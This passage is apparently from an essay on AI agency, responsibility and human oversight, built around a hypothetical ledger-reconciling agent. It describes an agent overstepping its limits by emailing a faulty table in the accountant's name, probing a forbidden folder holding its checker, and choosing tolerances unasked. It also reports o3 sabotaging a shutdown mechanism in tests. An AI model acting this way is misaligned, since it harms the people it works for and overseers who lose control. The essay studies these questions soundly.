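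Predictions based on a system's supposed goal have to be made before its behavior is observed, because one can always invent a goal that fits afterwards, such as saying that a rock wants to stay where it is. They also have to be better than the predictions from a simpler description. "It wants the room at 20 degrees" predicts a thermostat's behavior fairly well, but "it switches the boiler on below 20" predicts it better when the boiler breaks, because something that wanted a warm room would try another way of heating it.

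Some attributions to language models have already done badly by this standard. In Zhou and Ackerman's essay competition, "it wants to save the pandas" predicted a model's questionnaire answers well but was a poor predictor of how well the model would write.

Successful prediction may not show that a system *has* goals. A program that looked up its responses in an enormous table covering every possible ledger and error message would be as predictable as the agent, yet it seems wrong to say that it wanted anything. A defender of Dennett can reply that no such table could exist, because it would need too many entries. Any real system has to produce its behaviour from something more compact, and if the behaviour stays directed at one result through all sorts of obstacles, that compact something probably functions as a goal. This is a good reply, but it makes prediction *evidence* of goals, rather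 than all there is to having them, and it doesn't show whose goals they are.

### Action without understanding

The philosopher Luciano Floridi (2023) argues that language models separate agency from intelligence. According to *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, Moritz College of Law's summary of one of Floridi's lectures, AI systems act successfully on difficult problems "without any understanding, intention, or genuine reasoning". People used to assume that only something intelligent could do this.

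Luciano Floridi's 2023 article *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* accepts the popular comparison of language models to parrots only in part, because the models restructure their training material into new text instead of merely repeating it, and because he considers parrots more intelligent than any AI. His evidence that the models understand nothing came largely from their mistakes. For example, one model gave a foolish answer when asked for the name of Laura's mother's only daughter.

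Models have improved so much since early 2023 that this kind of mistake proves little about current ones. If mistakes count as evidence against understanding, a long record of success in unfamiliar cases should count as some evidence for it. This holds even if, as Floridi could say, a system might answer every such question correctly and still understand nothing about families.

Part of the disagreement is about words. Chai and Railton use "intelligence" for flexible problem-solving and think that it developed together with agency, since a system that acts can find out where its expectations were wrong. Floridi uses the word for something closer to understanding. The ledger agent plainly has some ability to solve problems flexibly, whether or not it has anything like understanding. Van Lier disagrees with Floridi about both intelligence and agency, holding that language models have some intelligence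 and doubting that they are agents.

In earlier work with Jeff Sanders, described by Popa, Floridi said that an agent interacts with its environment, operates without outside influence, and learns from its interactions. The ledger agent roughly fits this description, at least within a session. Floridi and Sanders deliberately left out goals because they wanted a description general enough to cover both people and machines. The computer ethicist Deborah Johnson objected that it leaves out the fact that people design AI systems to do particular jobs in a society, which matters a great deal to anyone deciding who is responsible.

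### An agent that exceeds its brief

Popa develops Johnson's objection. She adopts a minimal account of agency, in which an agent is distinct from its surroundings and acts by itself according to a goal or norm. An animal's goals come from survival and reproduction, whereas an AI system's come from the people who design, train and approve it. The system may set sub-goals, but these serve the goals it was designed for. Popa concludes that AI systems have a minimal kind of agency, but pursue goals that belong to people and can't be morally responsible.

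She discusses a robot toy that learns to run around a flat and injures a child. If one considers only what the toy learned, nobody seems to have done anything wrong. But the toy was meant to entertain the child, and everyone accepts that entertainment must not endanger a child. Given that purpose and norm, it's natural to ask why the designers didn't build in a safeguard.

Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, looks at who starts the work and who supervises it. He distinguishes several grades of agency:

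- Basic agency is pursuing goals in the light of representations of the world, as a robot does when it searches a room for objects of a certain shape and puts them in a bucket.
- Principled agency also keeps to rules about how to pursue the goals.
- Supervised agency does this under an authority who can step in and stop it.
- Responsible agency includes understanding criticism of one's conduct, and defending or changing the conduct in response.

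In Nyholm's view, a self-driving car has supervised agency, as a small child does. A child who plays with her toys while her father watches acts on her own initiative. If he asks her to rake the leaves and watches to make sure she does it properly, the two are collaborating, even if she does nearly all the raking. Automated cars and military robots are like the child raking leaves, because people choose the destination or the mission.

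Now suppose the ledger agent goes beyond its instructions. It finds the outdated exchange rates, drafts a new conversion table and emails it to the branch in the accountant's name. The table contains a mistake, and the branch underpays three suppliers by using it.

Popa's account deals with this well, because the agent was serving its purpose but broke another norm, that one doesn't write in someone's name without permission. A goal that nobody gave the agent is harder for her to explain. Suppose the agent keeps opening the forbidden folder that contains the checking program, even though the accountant has told it that the checker no longer counts. Human goals still explain why this is a fault, but predicting what the agent will do next requires describing what it is in fact pursuing. This aim also came out of a human research project, as Popa could point out, but it was a side effect of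 the project and not one of its goals. Human goals may therefore determine what counts as success for an AI agent without determining everything it pursues.

The email is harder for Nyholm's account to handle. The accountant started the reconciliation but not the correspondence with the branch, and she was asleep when the email went out. Nyholm also counts engineers who monitor a system and update it later as supervisors, so the agent may still count as supervised. But being able to update the agent later doesn't let engineers stop an email before it is sent. In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI identified its own agents a week after the attack had ended, too late to supervise what they did during it. Nyholm acknowledges that people may lose control of some machines, and says that his account doesn't cover them. It remains an open question how often people will lose control of capable agents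 for an hour or two.

One can also accept that an agent is supervised but doubt that it collaborates. A carpenter supervises her drill but doesn't work *with* it as she does with her apprentice, who knows what they are building and has agreed to help. If the ledger agent has no commitments of its own, it may be more like the drill than the apprentice. This would hardly weaken Nyholm's conclusion about people, since people are also responsible for how they use their tools.

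His line between supervised and responsible agency needs another look for a different reason. He denied responsible agency to cars because a car can't discuss the reasons for what it does, but the ledger agent can. If the accountant objects to the tolerance, it will explain the five cents, concede her point and rewrite the script. Such a conversation is no longer enough to establish responsible agency, because it is doubtful whether the reasons the agent gives are the ones that produced the tolerance, and whether her criticism will make any difference next month.

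### Agency that others confer

In Nyholm's scheme, an agent running the same script can go from supervised to unsupervised because the accountant has switched off her phone. Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents Without Agency*, go much further and deny that agency is a property of an individual system. Drawing on sociology and linguistic anthropology, they argue that people confer agency on one another, and sometimes on machines, by holding them to account. They propose studying when and why people do this. In one experiment, some people who had talked to a chatbot later described it as an agent and others did not.

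Agency can be divided into flexibility and accountability. Flexibility is the ability to control one's behaviour, design it for a purpose, and anticipate how others will react. Accountability means that others may praise or blame the agent, and that it has entitlements and obligations. Timaite and Castelle examined six definitions of agents from 1990s AI research. All six included control and design, but only one mentioned any part of accountability, namely obligation.

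The ledger agent has plenty of flexibility, but the accountant doesn't expect it to feel that it owes her anything, even if she curses it. Timaite and Castelle suggest asking whether people would give an AI agent a present and expect one in return. As long as that sounds absurd, they think, there is little agency in "AI agents". They were confident on these grounds that 2025 would not be the year of the AI agent. Yet people gave agents an enormous amount of programming work without expecting them to feel any such obligation, which suggests that accountability is not what makes agents useful.

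The theory also has trouble accounting for agents that nobody has noticed. A burglar in an empty house acts for a goal before anyone holds him to account. If a software agent copies a firm's files on Friday and the firm finds out on Monday, the agent was already pursuing those files on Friday. To this extent, agency does depend on the system. Timaite and Castelle's own notion of flexibility seems to allow for this, since an agent either controls its behaviour or doesn't.

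Timaite and Castelle's argument is stronger when applied to entitlement and obligation. You can't tell whether a self-driving car is allowed to carry passengers in San Francisco by examining the car. California has both granted and withdrawn permission for such cars, and the cars didn't have to change for their legal status to change. Timaite and Castelle also warn that a company gains from talk of increasingly independent agents if the public then blames the agent for what the company's product did.

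If their objection to talk of "more" or "less" agency is correct, it undermines Boddy and Joseph's proposal, because a regulator can't cap something that isn't a quantity. But the regulator could stop using the word "agency" and still limit how many hours a system may run without consulting anyone, since those hours can be counted whether or not anybody regards the system as an agent.

### Without volition, or without judgment

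Views of agency differ on how much agency the ledger agent loses if it has no ends of its own, or if it can't tell what matters in a case that no rule settles.

| View | Effect of lacking volition | Effect of lacking judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Chai and Railton | It stays goal-directed, but with less autonomy, since its ends come from outside | It decides and monitors itself less well, but remains an agent |
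| Boddy and Joseph | It may hold its preferences less rigidly | None directly; it may even act more independently, because it doesn't see when to ask |
| Dennett | None, as long as its goals predict what it does | Its goals predict less, because the stance assumes sensible behaviour |
| Floridi | None | None |
| Popa | It keeps minimal agency and lacks moral agency | It keeps minimal agency |
| Nyholm | It works on other people's initiative, so it doesn't act independently | It can't be a responsible agent |
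| Timaite and Castelle | It depends on whether people still hold it to account | It gives people a reason not to grant it entitlements |

Under all of these views, a lack of volition or judgment does not by itself make the ledger agent a mere formula. Someone who argues that it isn't an agent because it has no will therefore needs a stricter notion of agency, such as van Lier's. Without volition or judgment, the ledger agent would lose some autonomy and, above all, moral agency.

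Chai and Railton point to a weaker kind of accountability that might not require either capacity. Companies and public institutions pursue goals, outlive their members and can lose money or their licence when they break the law, although a company has no unified mind and no moral emotions. Chai and Railton think that AI agents could be accountable in much the same way, because they can also gain or lose as they pursue their goals. Holding an agent accountable in this sense may be a good way to influence its behaviour, but it doesn't show that the agent would *deserve* a penalty. A company also differs from an AI agent because it has people inside it who can recognise that what it did was wrong.

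Blame normally presupposes that a person could have seen the reason against what they did, which takes judgment. Deserving blame probably also takes some volition. A system that could only follow its instructions would be a poor target for blame when those instructions were wicked. To deserve blame, it would have to be able to set its instructions aside for a reason it accepted, and a system that can do that already has at least one goal beyond those in its instructions.

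Whether a system's interests count morally is a separate question from what kind of agency it has. People can wrong a newborn baby, even though the baby can't do wrong. Companies are closer to the reverse, since people blame them but seldom suppose that they suffer. An AI system could be in either position. If the ledger agent turned out to suffer when users abused it, they would have a reason to stop, even if it had no more judgment than a baby. An agent that scored highly on all seven capacities might still feel nothing.

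## Why people answer for AI-assisted work

When the ledger agent emailed a faulty conversion table to the branch in the accountant's name, the branch underpaid three suppliers. The suppliers will telephone the firm, not the agent, and somebody there will have to explain what happened and pay the shortfall. Most people would think this right, although nobody at the firm wrote the table or knew about it until the morning. The several reasons for thinking so are easy to confuse because, for now, they all support holding the same people responsible. They would no longer all do so if AI systems came to judge better than people do.

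### Four reasons to hold people answerable

One reason is that the accountant started the agent and could have stopped it. According to *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), a machine's manufacturer normally specifies what it will do, and an operator who switches it on signals that she accepts responsibility for the results. If she burns down her house while using a candle properly, she is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because people don't commonly expect candles to do that.

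This reason applies only to the extent that the person can control the AI. The accountant could have stopped the agent at four in the afternoon, but not twelve hours later, when she was asleep. If the agent had better judgment, she could still stop it, but doing so would be less useful. If it were right in nine out of ten of its disagreements with her, stopping it whenever she disagreed would usually make things worse, and a sensible person would soon leave it alone. She would still answer for having set it to work, though hardly for each decision as if she had made it herself.

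Another reason is that people can justify what they did and be penalized for it. The IBM slide from 1979 relies on this. Matthias explains that calling someone responsible means either that she should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs, or that others may properly resent, thank, blame or praise her. The agent can already offer an explanation, though perhaps not the true one. If it judged better than the accountant, she might have little to add beyond "it's usually right", which is a reason to rely on the agent but doesn't explain this particular table. The point about penalties is stronger. The agent has no salary to lose, and better judgment wouldn't give it anything to lose, though a legislature could by letting AI systems hold property.

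*Heavy is the Head*, an essay by a manager who analyses data about employees, gives a third reason. It argues that even if self-driving cars became far safer than human drivers, people would still want a person to answer for the death when one of the cars killed somebody. The essay also cites a rule of Roman law under which a judge who gave a corrupt or improper verdict had "made the case their own" and had to repay the injured party.

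The suppliers did their work, so the firm owes them the money, an explanation and some assurance that the error won't happen again. Wanting someone to answer wouldn't by itself show that anyone should, since people also look for someone to blame after an earthquake. The suppliers' claims don't depend on the agent's average record. If its errors fell from one payment in a hundred to one in ten thousand, a supplier who suffered an error would be just as short of money. Better AI judgment would therefore weaken this reason less than the other three.

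It doesn't determine who should answer, though, and not everyone would be a fair choice. The essay compares heading such a department to being a "human shield", and argues that part of the salary is for being held accountable when something goes wrong. That can be fair if the person has authority over the work, as a ship's captain does. If she has no time or power to challenge the decisions, the suppliers learn who is responsible but get little explanation.

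The last reason is that people take more care when they bear the losses from their mistakes. Suppose that reviewing the agent's outgoing emails costs the firm $200 a month and reduces the monthly chance of a $10,000 error from 5% to 1%. The review prevents an average loss of $400 a month (4% of $10,000), so it is worth doing. But if the suppliers bore the loss, the firm would be spending $200 a month to protect other people's money and might well stop.

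If a better agent made this error in only 0.5% of months without a review and 0.1% with one, the review would prevent an average loss of $40 a month, and the firm would be right to drop it. The firm should still pay for errors, because that gives it a reason to choose a good agent and to notice when a new version is worse. The incentive argument would still support making people pay for errors, but it would no longer support making them check everything. It might also support shifting some of the cost to the company that trained the model, if that company could prevent such errors more cheaply than its customers could.

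Better AI judgment would therefore weaken the case for having people make every decision much more than it would weaken the case for having them answer for the results.

### What nobody could foresee

Matthias argues that sometimes nobody can fairly be held responsible for what a learning machine does. In his view, a person is responsible only if she knows the relevant facts and can choose between alternatives based on them. A machine that learns while it works can change its own rules, so neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict what it will do.

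One of Matthias's examples is a set of lifts that adapt to the traffic in a tall office building. They leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, which costs a great deal of money. The manufacturer can say that the lifts had adjusted their own settings since it installed them. It also can't promise to remove all such errors, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some. Matthias also gives the example of the robot toy that Popa discusses, which learns to run and injures a child.

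Matthias thinks giving up such machines is unrealistic, so society will have to face a "responsibility gap". Veluwenkamp (2022) defines these gaps in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* as situations in which no moral agent is responsible.

Having a person check the machine's work is not always a solution. Matthias describes a system that diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images and is meant for places without an experienced pathologist. If those places had an expert to confirm each diagnosis, they would not need the system. Similarly, the accountant set her agent to run at night, and it would be of little use if she had to stay up and watch it.

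The ledger agent doesn't fit the argument quite as well as the lifts do. Its model doesn't usually learn from one night to the next, so the developer can test the same model that the accountant uses. But the developer has never seen her files, and nobody wrote the rules by which the model responds to them, so nobody could have predicted that it would choose five cents.

How much follows from this depends on what a person has to foresee. Anyone familiar with such agents could have predicted that it would decide whatever the accountant left open, and sometimes decide badly. The owner of a dog that bites can't tell which visitor it will bite next, but he still answers for leaving the gate open. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) give a simpler case in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. Someone who knowingly decides an important matter by tossing a coin can't blame the coin,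 even though nobody could have predicted how it would land.

Matthias allows something similar in a footnote, saying the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lifts without a proper warning. He treats this as a separate point, and he is right that taking a risk differs from choosing the result. If the five-cent tolerance hides a theft, the accountant was careless, but she didn't help commit it. If harm happens even though everyone took reasonable care, there may be nobody to blame.

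Compensation is simpler, because the law can make a firm pay even when nobody was at fault. Matthias mostly treats moral responsibility and legal liability together, but he notes that taxes and insurance already spread the cost of accidents for which no one is to blame. Payment may be most of what matters to the three suppliers. The parents of an injured child would probably want more than money, so compensation would not close the responsibility gap for them.

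### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven try to say what kind of control would prevent a gap in responsibility. They were writing mainly about weapons that select their own targets. Many governments and campaigners had agreed that such weapons should stay under "meaningful human control", but nobody had explained in detail what that meant. They argue that control depends on how the system responds to people's reasons, and on whether somebody understands it well enough to answer for it. A person doesn't have to approve each action at the time. Having a person present isn't enough either, since someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on controls very little.

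They call the first condition tracking. The system's behaviour has to follow the human moral reasons and the facts that are relevant in the situation, so that it would behave differently if those were different. They illustrate this with a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It gave good results, but it was only detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

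The accountant's script has the same fault. She cares whether a difference is innocent, but the script checks only whether it is small. In a month without theft, it produces exactly the results she wants, so a month of good results is little evidence that she is in control. Her control depends on what the script would do if the three-cent differences were thefts, and it would accept them.

The agent that wrote the script might pass this test, because a memo about thefts at the branch would probably have changed what it wrote. But a memo wouldn't change what the finished script does. An agent can respond to a person's reasons while it works and still produce something that does not respond to them.

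The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. She must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how an organisation can fail this condition even when everyone in it means well. The programmers of a weapon know its limits but assume that the commanders answer for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. There is a responsibility gap because nobody meets both requirements.

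This could easily happen with the ledgers. Engineers at the software firm know that the agent sets tolerances without asking, but assume that customers check them. The accountant knows that she answers for the books, but thinks the script matches only identical amounts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore agree with Matthias that gaps can occur. They disagree with his claim that learning machines make gaps unavoidable, because people can arrange the work so that someone both understands what the system does and knows that they answer for it.

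The software firm could fix this easily by having the agent list, in plain words, every rule it chose for itself. If the agent wrote "I treated differences of up to five cents as matches", the accountant could understand what she was accepting. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think designers have a duty to make this kind of inspection possible. People can also change the surroundings instead of the machine. The two authors suggest separate lanes for automated cars that can't yet deal safely with cyclists, and the firm could likewise stop the agent from sending email.

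A system can meet both conditions and still do harm, because the conditions help ensure that someone is responsible, not that they act well. For example, a commander who uses a weapon because it can't comply with the laws of war has meaningful control over it and is plainly guilty.

As AI systems improve, they might also meet one of the two conditions but not the other. A system with excellent judgment should be better at tracking what people care about. But if its judgment were good enough, perhaps nobody would be able to understand what it might do, and tracing would fail. Nyholm's view that people supervise such machines as partners in a collaboration faces the same difficulty, because supervising work requires some understanding of it.

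### Authors, inventors and defendants

Courts, public offices and journals can't wait for philosophers to agree, so they have set their own rules. The best-known American case began when Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register the copyright in a picture. The Copyright Office refused his application, in which he named his program, the Creativity Machine, as the sole author and himself as the owner, and wrote that the machine had created the picture autonomously.

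In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal to register a copyright for an AI-generated image, ruling that copyright law requires a human author. The statute doesn't define "author", so the judges looked at its other provisions about authors, which make little sense for a machine. A copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, some rights pass to a widow, widower or children when the author dies, and an owner has to sign to transfer a copyright.

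Because the statute says that joint authors intend to combine their contributions, the judges also wrote that machines "lack minds and do not intend anything". This is the closest the decision comes to a finding about volition, and the result doesn't depend on it. The judges said that no single feature on their list was necessary for authorship. For example, married women in the nineteenth century were authors even when the law didn't let them own property. On this reading of the statute, a machine that had intentions would still not be an author unless Congress changed the law.

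The decision leaves open whether building and using the machine could have made Thaler himself the author. The court didn't consider that argument because he had given it up in the Copyright Office proceedings. On 2 March 2026, the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear his appeal, according to Bomboy's *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* (2026). Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026) points out that this leaves the ruling in place but still lets the justices take up the question in a later case.

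The U.S. Copyright Office has addressed the more common situation, in which a person uses an AI system and claims the result. Its January 2025 report concludes that copyright can protect such a result only where a human author "has determined sufficient expressive elements" (*Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report*, 2025). Prompts alone don't give a person enough control for that. The Office tried a prompt for a picture of a cat in a robe. The prompt didn't specify the cat's breed, colouring, size, pose or expression, and the picture also contained an incongruous human hand, according to the Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2*.

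As with the 243 scripts, the person who typed the prompt didn't choose those details. She can still gain protection for what she contributes, such as her own writing or drawing if it is recognisable in the result.

The Office limited its finding about prompts to the technology that was generally available, as the passage quoted in IPWatchdog's *Part Two* (2025) shows. A tool that gave people much finer control could therefore change that finding even if the law stayed the same.

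The test here is control over expression, which has little to do with who answers for the consequences. The accountant may have no copyright in the parts of the script that the agent wrote, in which case she couldn't stop a rival from copying them. But lacking copyright wouldn't help her if a supplier complained about what the script had done.

Under the US patent office's inventorship guidance of November 2025, the inventor is the person who conceived the invention, and an AI system is a tool, much like laboratory equipment. If the accountant worked out a new way of matching split payments and the agent turned it into code, she could be the inventor. If she asked only for something faster and the agent came up with the method, she set the goal and recognised a good result, which are the two roles the common account gives people. Neither amounts to conceiving the invention, so there might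 be no inventor at all.

A chatbot can't be an author of a journal article under the widely used rules of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, because it can't be responsible for the article's accuracy and integrity. The human authors have to say how they used AI, and they answer for everything in the paper, including any references a model invented. Even an agent that did most of the work couldn't be an author, because authors may have to reply to critics, correct the record or face an investigation years after the agent's session ended.

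California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit over harm by saying that the system caused the harm autonomously. If the suppliers sued under Californian law, the firm couldn't defend itself by saying that the agent had acted on its own. It could still raise other defences, such as that the harm was unforeseeable. AB 316 therefore removes the defence that would most easily create a responsibility gap, but leaves the courts to decide Matthias's harder question, what the firm should have foreseen.

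All of these rules can be applied without deciding whether AI systems have volition. The copyright and patent rules concern what a person contributed, and the journals' rule concerns who can take responsibility for a paper. AB 316 applies even if the system did act on its own. The rules are therefore not evidence that AI systems lack goals, and proof that some systems have goals wouldn't overturn them.

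### Making the agent pay

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that holding people liable will not be enough. They compare AI agents to employees. If a Wal-Mart employee went on a murderous rampage, they say, it would be perverse to hold only Wal-Mart liable, because the company could seldom have known what he was planning, whereas he could have chosen not to do it. They expect AI agents to cause harm that no person was well placed to prevent, and want the law to give the agents themselves a reason not to cause it.

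Legal authorities would first have to work out which agent to penalise. Arbel and colleagues imagine a householder who lets an AI agent improve a slow internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and consults models from other companies. Later, the FBI calls because the household has been using a defence contractor's network. By then some of the agents no longer exist, and the rest all deny wrongdoing.

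They distinguish between "thin" identity, which connects an AI system's action to a human being, and "thick" identity, which picks out a lasting agent with a coherent set of goals. Penalizing an agent requires thick identity. If Betty misbehaves and the authorities always punish her identical twin, Anna, then Betty has no reason to stop unless she cares about Anna. Penalizing the agents that attacked Hugging Face would raise this problem on a large scale, because a penalty for one would deter the others only if they shared its goals.

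Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which people would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. An AI system could act for it only with a secure digital certificate, so every official act would be traceable to the company and its registered human owners. The owners could be liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented. Arbel and colleagues expect the company to become one coherent agent over time. Every AI system needs money and computing power to achieve its goals, so the systems in charge would share control only with others that had the same goals, and badly run A-corps would go out of business.

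Unlike the existing rules, this proposal depends on the premise that AI agents already make their own decisions in pursuit of their own goals. Arbel and colleagues argue that an agent's goals come from its training, its standing instructions, the user's request and its saved memories, and that no person fully controls or observes this mixture. They also cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial trials. The model resisted less when the prompt told it to allow "the machine", instead of "yourself", to be shut down.

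The evidence supports part of the premise, since it shows that agents sometimes pursue goals nobody intended. But an unintended goal isn't necessarily the agent's own. If the ledger agent misreads its brief and works on the wrong task, it has a goal nobody intended, but it might drop that goal as soon as somebody corrects it. Arbel and colleagues can accept this. They say their argument is purely practical and requires only that agents behave as if they were pursuing goals, which is less than volition as philosophers usually understand it.

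Their argument does require agents to respond to penalties. The judges in Thaler's case assumed that current machines don't respond to economic incentives, but allowed that future ones might. Arbel and colleagues disagree and built a simulation to show that language models change their behaviour as the legal payoffs change. But Zhou and Ackerman found that models wrote no better when success would bring about an outcome the models had ranked highly.

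Both findings could be right. An agent told to run a business at a profit will probably treat a fine as a cost, because avoiding fines is part of the task, so a fine might stop it from cheating suppliers on its owner's behalf. It is less clear that a fine would deter an agent with an aim its owner never gave it, such as finding out how a checking program works, and such agents are the main reason for wanting direct penalties. Arbel and colleagues would answer that any agent needs resources, whatever its aim. That is a good answer for an agent with long-term plans, but an agent that can achieve its aim immediately has little reason to protect its future computing budget.

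A-corps could also weaken their owners' incentives to prevent mistakes. Part of their appeal is that an owner could give an agent some money without risking the rest of her own. Suppose the accountant's firm put the ledger agent in an A-corp with $4,000, and the agent's mistake cost the suppliers $10,000. Unless the firm could reasonably have prevented the mistake, the suppliers might be left $6,000 short. Lawmakers could require A-corps to carry insurance or hold more money, as they already do for some risky businesses. The insurer would then need someone at the firm to explain how it supervised the agent.

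## When the person decides in name only

The accountant may truthfully tell an insurer that she supervised the ledger agent by approving every script before it ran, but her approval may not have affected the result. An approval is a real decision only if the person would have rejected worse work. If she would have approved a tolerance of five dollars as readily as one of five cents, the agent chose the tolerance, even though she approved it.

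### Approving without looking

Until August 2026, Claude Code usually asked the user by default before it ran a command or changed a file, though users could turn these requests off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and that this rises to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also increase with experience, from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it next stops.

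Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. A newcomer who approves every step has little reason to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent work and watches for trouble. This is plausible, since good managers treat trusted juniors in much the same way. But Anthropic notes that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, and that some of the rise in automatic approval may just be people changing a default setting they dislike. It adds that software is unusually easy to check. People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed at the start from those who gave up after ten. The Decoder points out that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without interrupting.

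Not every interruption is a sign of vigilance. In a sample of 500,000, people were supplying missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, while in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. If those shares hold for experienced users, who interrupt 9% of turns, they correct the agent or give it missing context in about 3% of turns. The study doesn't show how often the agent needed this help, so we can't tell whether 3% is enough.

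On complex tasks, Claude stops to ask a question more often than people interrupt it, and 35% of its stops offer the user a choice between approaches. This returns some planning decisions to the user, but Claude selects which ones. An accountant who has answered three sensible questions about file formats may feel that she directed the work, although Claude never asked her what tolerance to use.

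Approving each step by hand doesn't guarantee that the person is really deciding, either. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests, though most requests are for harmless commands and deserve approval. Better evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which the text of one request changed partway through each session to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

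An automatic checker blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, including all but six of the ones people caught. Requiring a person's approval as well would have raised the total only from 937 to 943.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the checker the default. The testers also had none of their own code at risk, so they were probably less careful than an owner would be. That doesn't easily explain why they got worse during a session, since they had just as little at stake at the beginning. A blog post, *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026), describes a similar pattern in a study of more than 11,000 reviews of agents' code. As people used the agents for longer, approval rates rose by 14.5 percentage points and comments on individual lines fell by 22%, though better code could explain some of the change.

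The checker would not have helped with the accountant's tolerance, because it looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. She would have had a better chance of catching it if the agent had shown it to her in a plan. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual requests, so they evidently object when they see something they have views about.

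### Accepting a wrong answer

A person can also read the agent's work and adopt its conclusion with little scrutiny, instead of using her own judgment. Shaw and Nave (2026) call this "cognitive surrender" in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They distinguish it from handing over a well-defined task, as people do when they use a calculator.

Three experiments involved 1,372 people and 9,593 trials. Participants answered reasoning questions and could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly. Participants consulted it on more than half of the trials. In the first experiment, their accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than people without a chatbot achieved when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using it also made people more confident, even when they had made mistakes.

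These figures don't show that it was foolish to use the chatbot. If it is right with probability p, the average change in accuracy is

25p − 15(1 − p)

percentage points, which is positive whenever p is above 37.5%. The problem comes when an employer counts the person as a check on the AI system. If her accuracy rises and falls with the system's, she isn't catching many of its errors, and her extra confidence may persuade colleagues that she is.

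When participants earned money for correct answers and learned after each question whether they were right, they rejected 42% of the faulty advice, up from 20% but still less than half, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. Shaw cautions that the experiments used structured puzzles and don't give a complete picture of how people use AI.

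People can learn whether to trust an adviser if they find out when it was wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had participants answer 30 questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then discuss five of them with an adviser, usually a language model. In the early conversations, some models always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they went on to trust the helpful models 67% of the time and the unhelpful ones 21%. Without that feedback, the helpful models persuaded people 38% of the time and the unhelpful ones 48%. Jones and colleagues conclude that without feedback a good record gave a model no advantage.

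The questions were deliberately hard. In a preliminary test, people got only 47% right with two options to choose from, so they had little knowledge to rely on. The accountant knows far more about ledgers than those participants knew about physics. But she gets hardly any feedback on the tolerance, because a theft that the script hides produces no error message. She might learn about the theft from an auditor a year later, or never. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports a related effect, even when the advice is wrong and accuracy earns a reward. "I don't know why these payments are three cents short" might be the most useful thing the accountant could say.

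### More work than anyone can read

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 changes to a firm's records in a month and gets 5% of them wrong. A careful reviewer catches 80% of the errors in whatever she reads. If she reads everything, she catches 40 of the 50 errors, so 10 remain and 1% of the changes are wrong. If she has time to read only a quarter, that quarter contains about 12.5 errors, of which she catches 10. Now 40 remain, and 4% of the changes are wrong. In general, the share still wrong after the review is

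e(1 − rc)

where e is the agent's error rate, r is the share of changes she reads, and c is the share of errors she catches in what she reads.

Reading faster won't help if it makes her less careful. If she skims all 1,000 changes and catches only 20% of the errors, 40 remain, as many as when she read a quarter properly. The work would look much better supervised, though, because her initials would be on every change. She would do better to pick out the riskiest quarter and read it carefully. If that quarter contains half of the errors, she catches 20 and leaves 30.

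A more accurate agent can leave the firm with more errors if it also works faster. Suppose a new agent gets only 2% of its changes wrong but makes 4,000 a month, while the reviewer can still read only 1,000. That makes 80 errors a month, about 20 of them in the changes she reads. She catches 16 of those, so 64 remain, compared with 10 when she could read all of the old agent's work. To leave no more than 10, the new agent's error rate would have to be about 0.3% or lower.

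In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) define the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight that work needs and the oversight it gets. They expect automation to widen the gap in some ways and narrow it in others. Agents produce more for people to review, but they may also make fewer mistakes, keep fuller records than people do, and help with the reviewing.

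The calculation also assumes, optimistically, that the reviewer stays equally alert as errors become rarer. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, observe that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people become complacent. The effect is older than language models. In a 1999 flight-simulation experiment by Skitka and colleagues, recounted in *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp*, people with an automated aid missed 41% of the problems it failed to warn them about, compared with 3% for people working without an aid.

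### When the assistant supplies the goal

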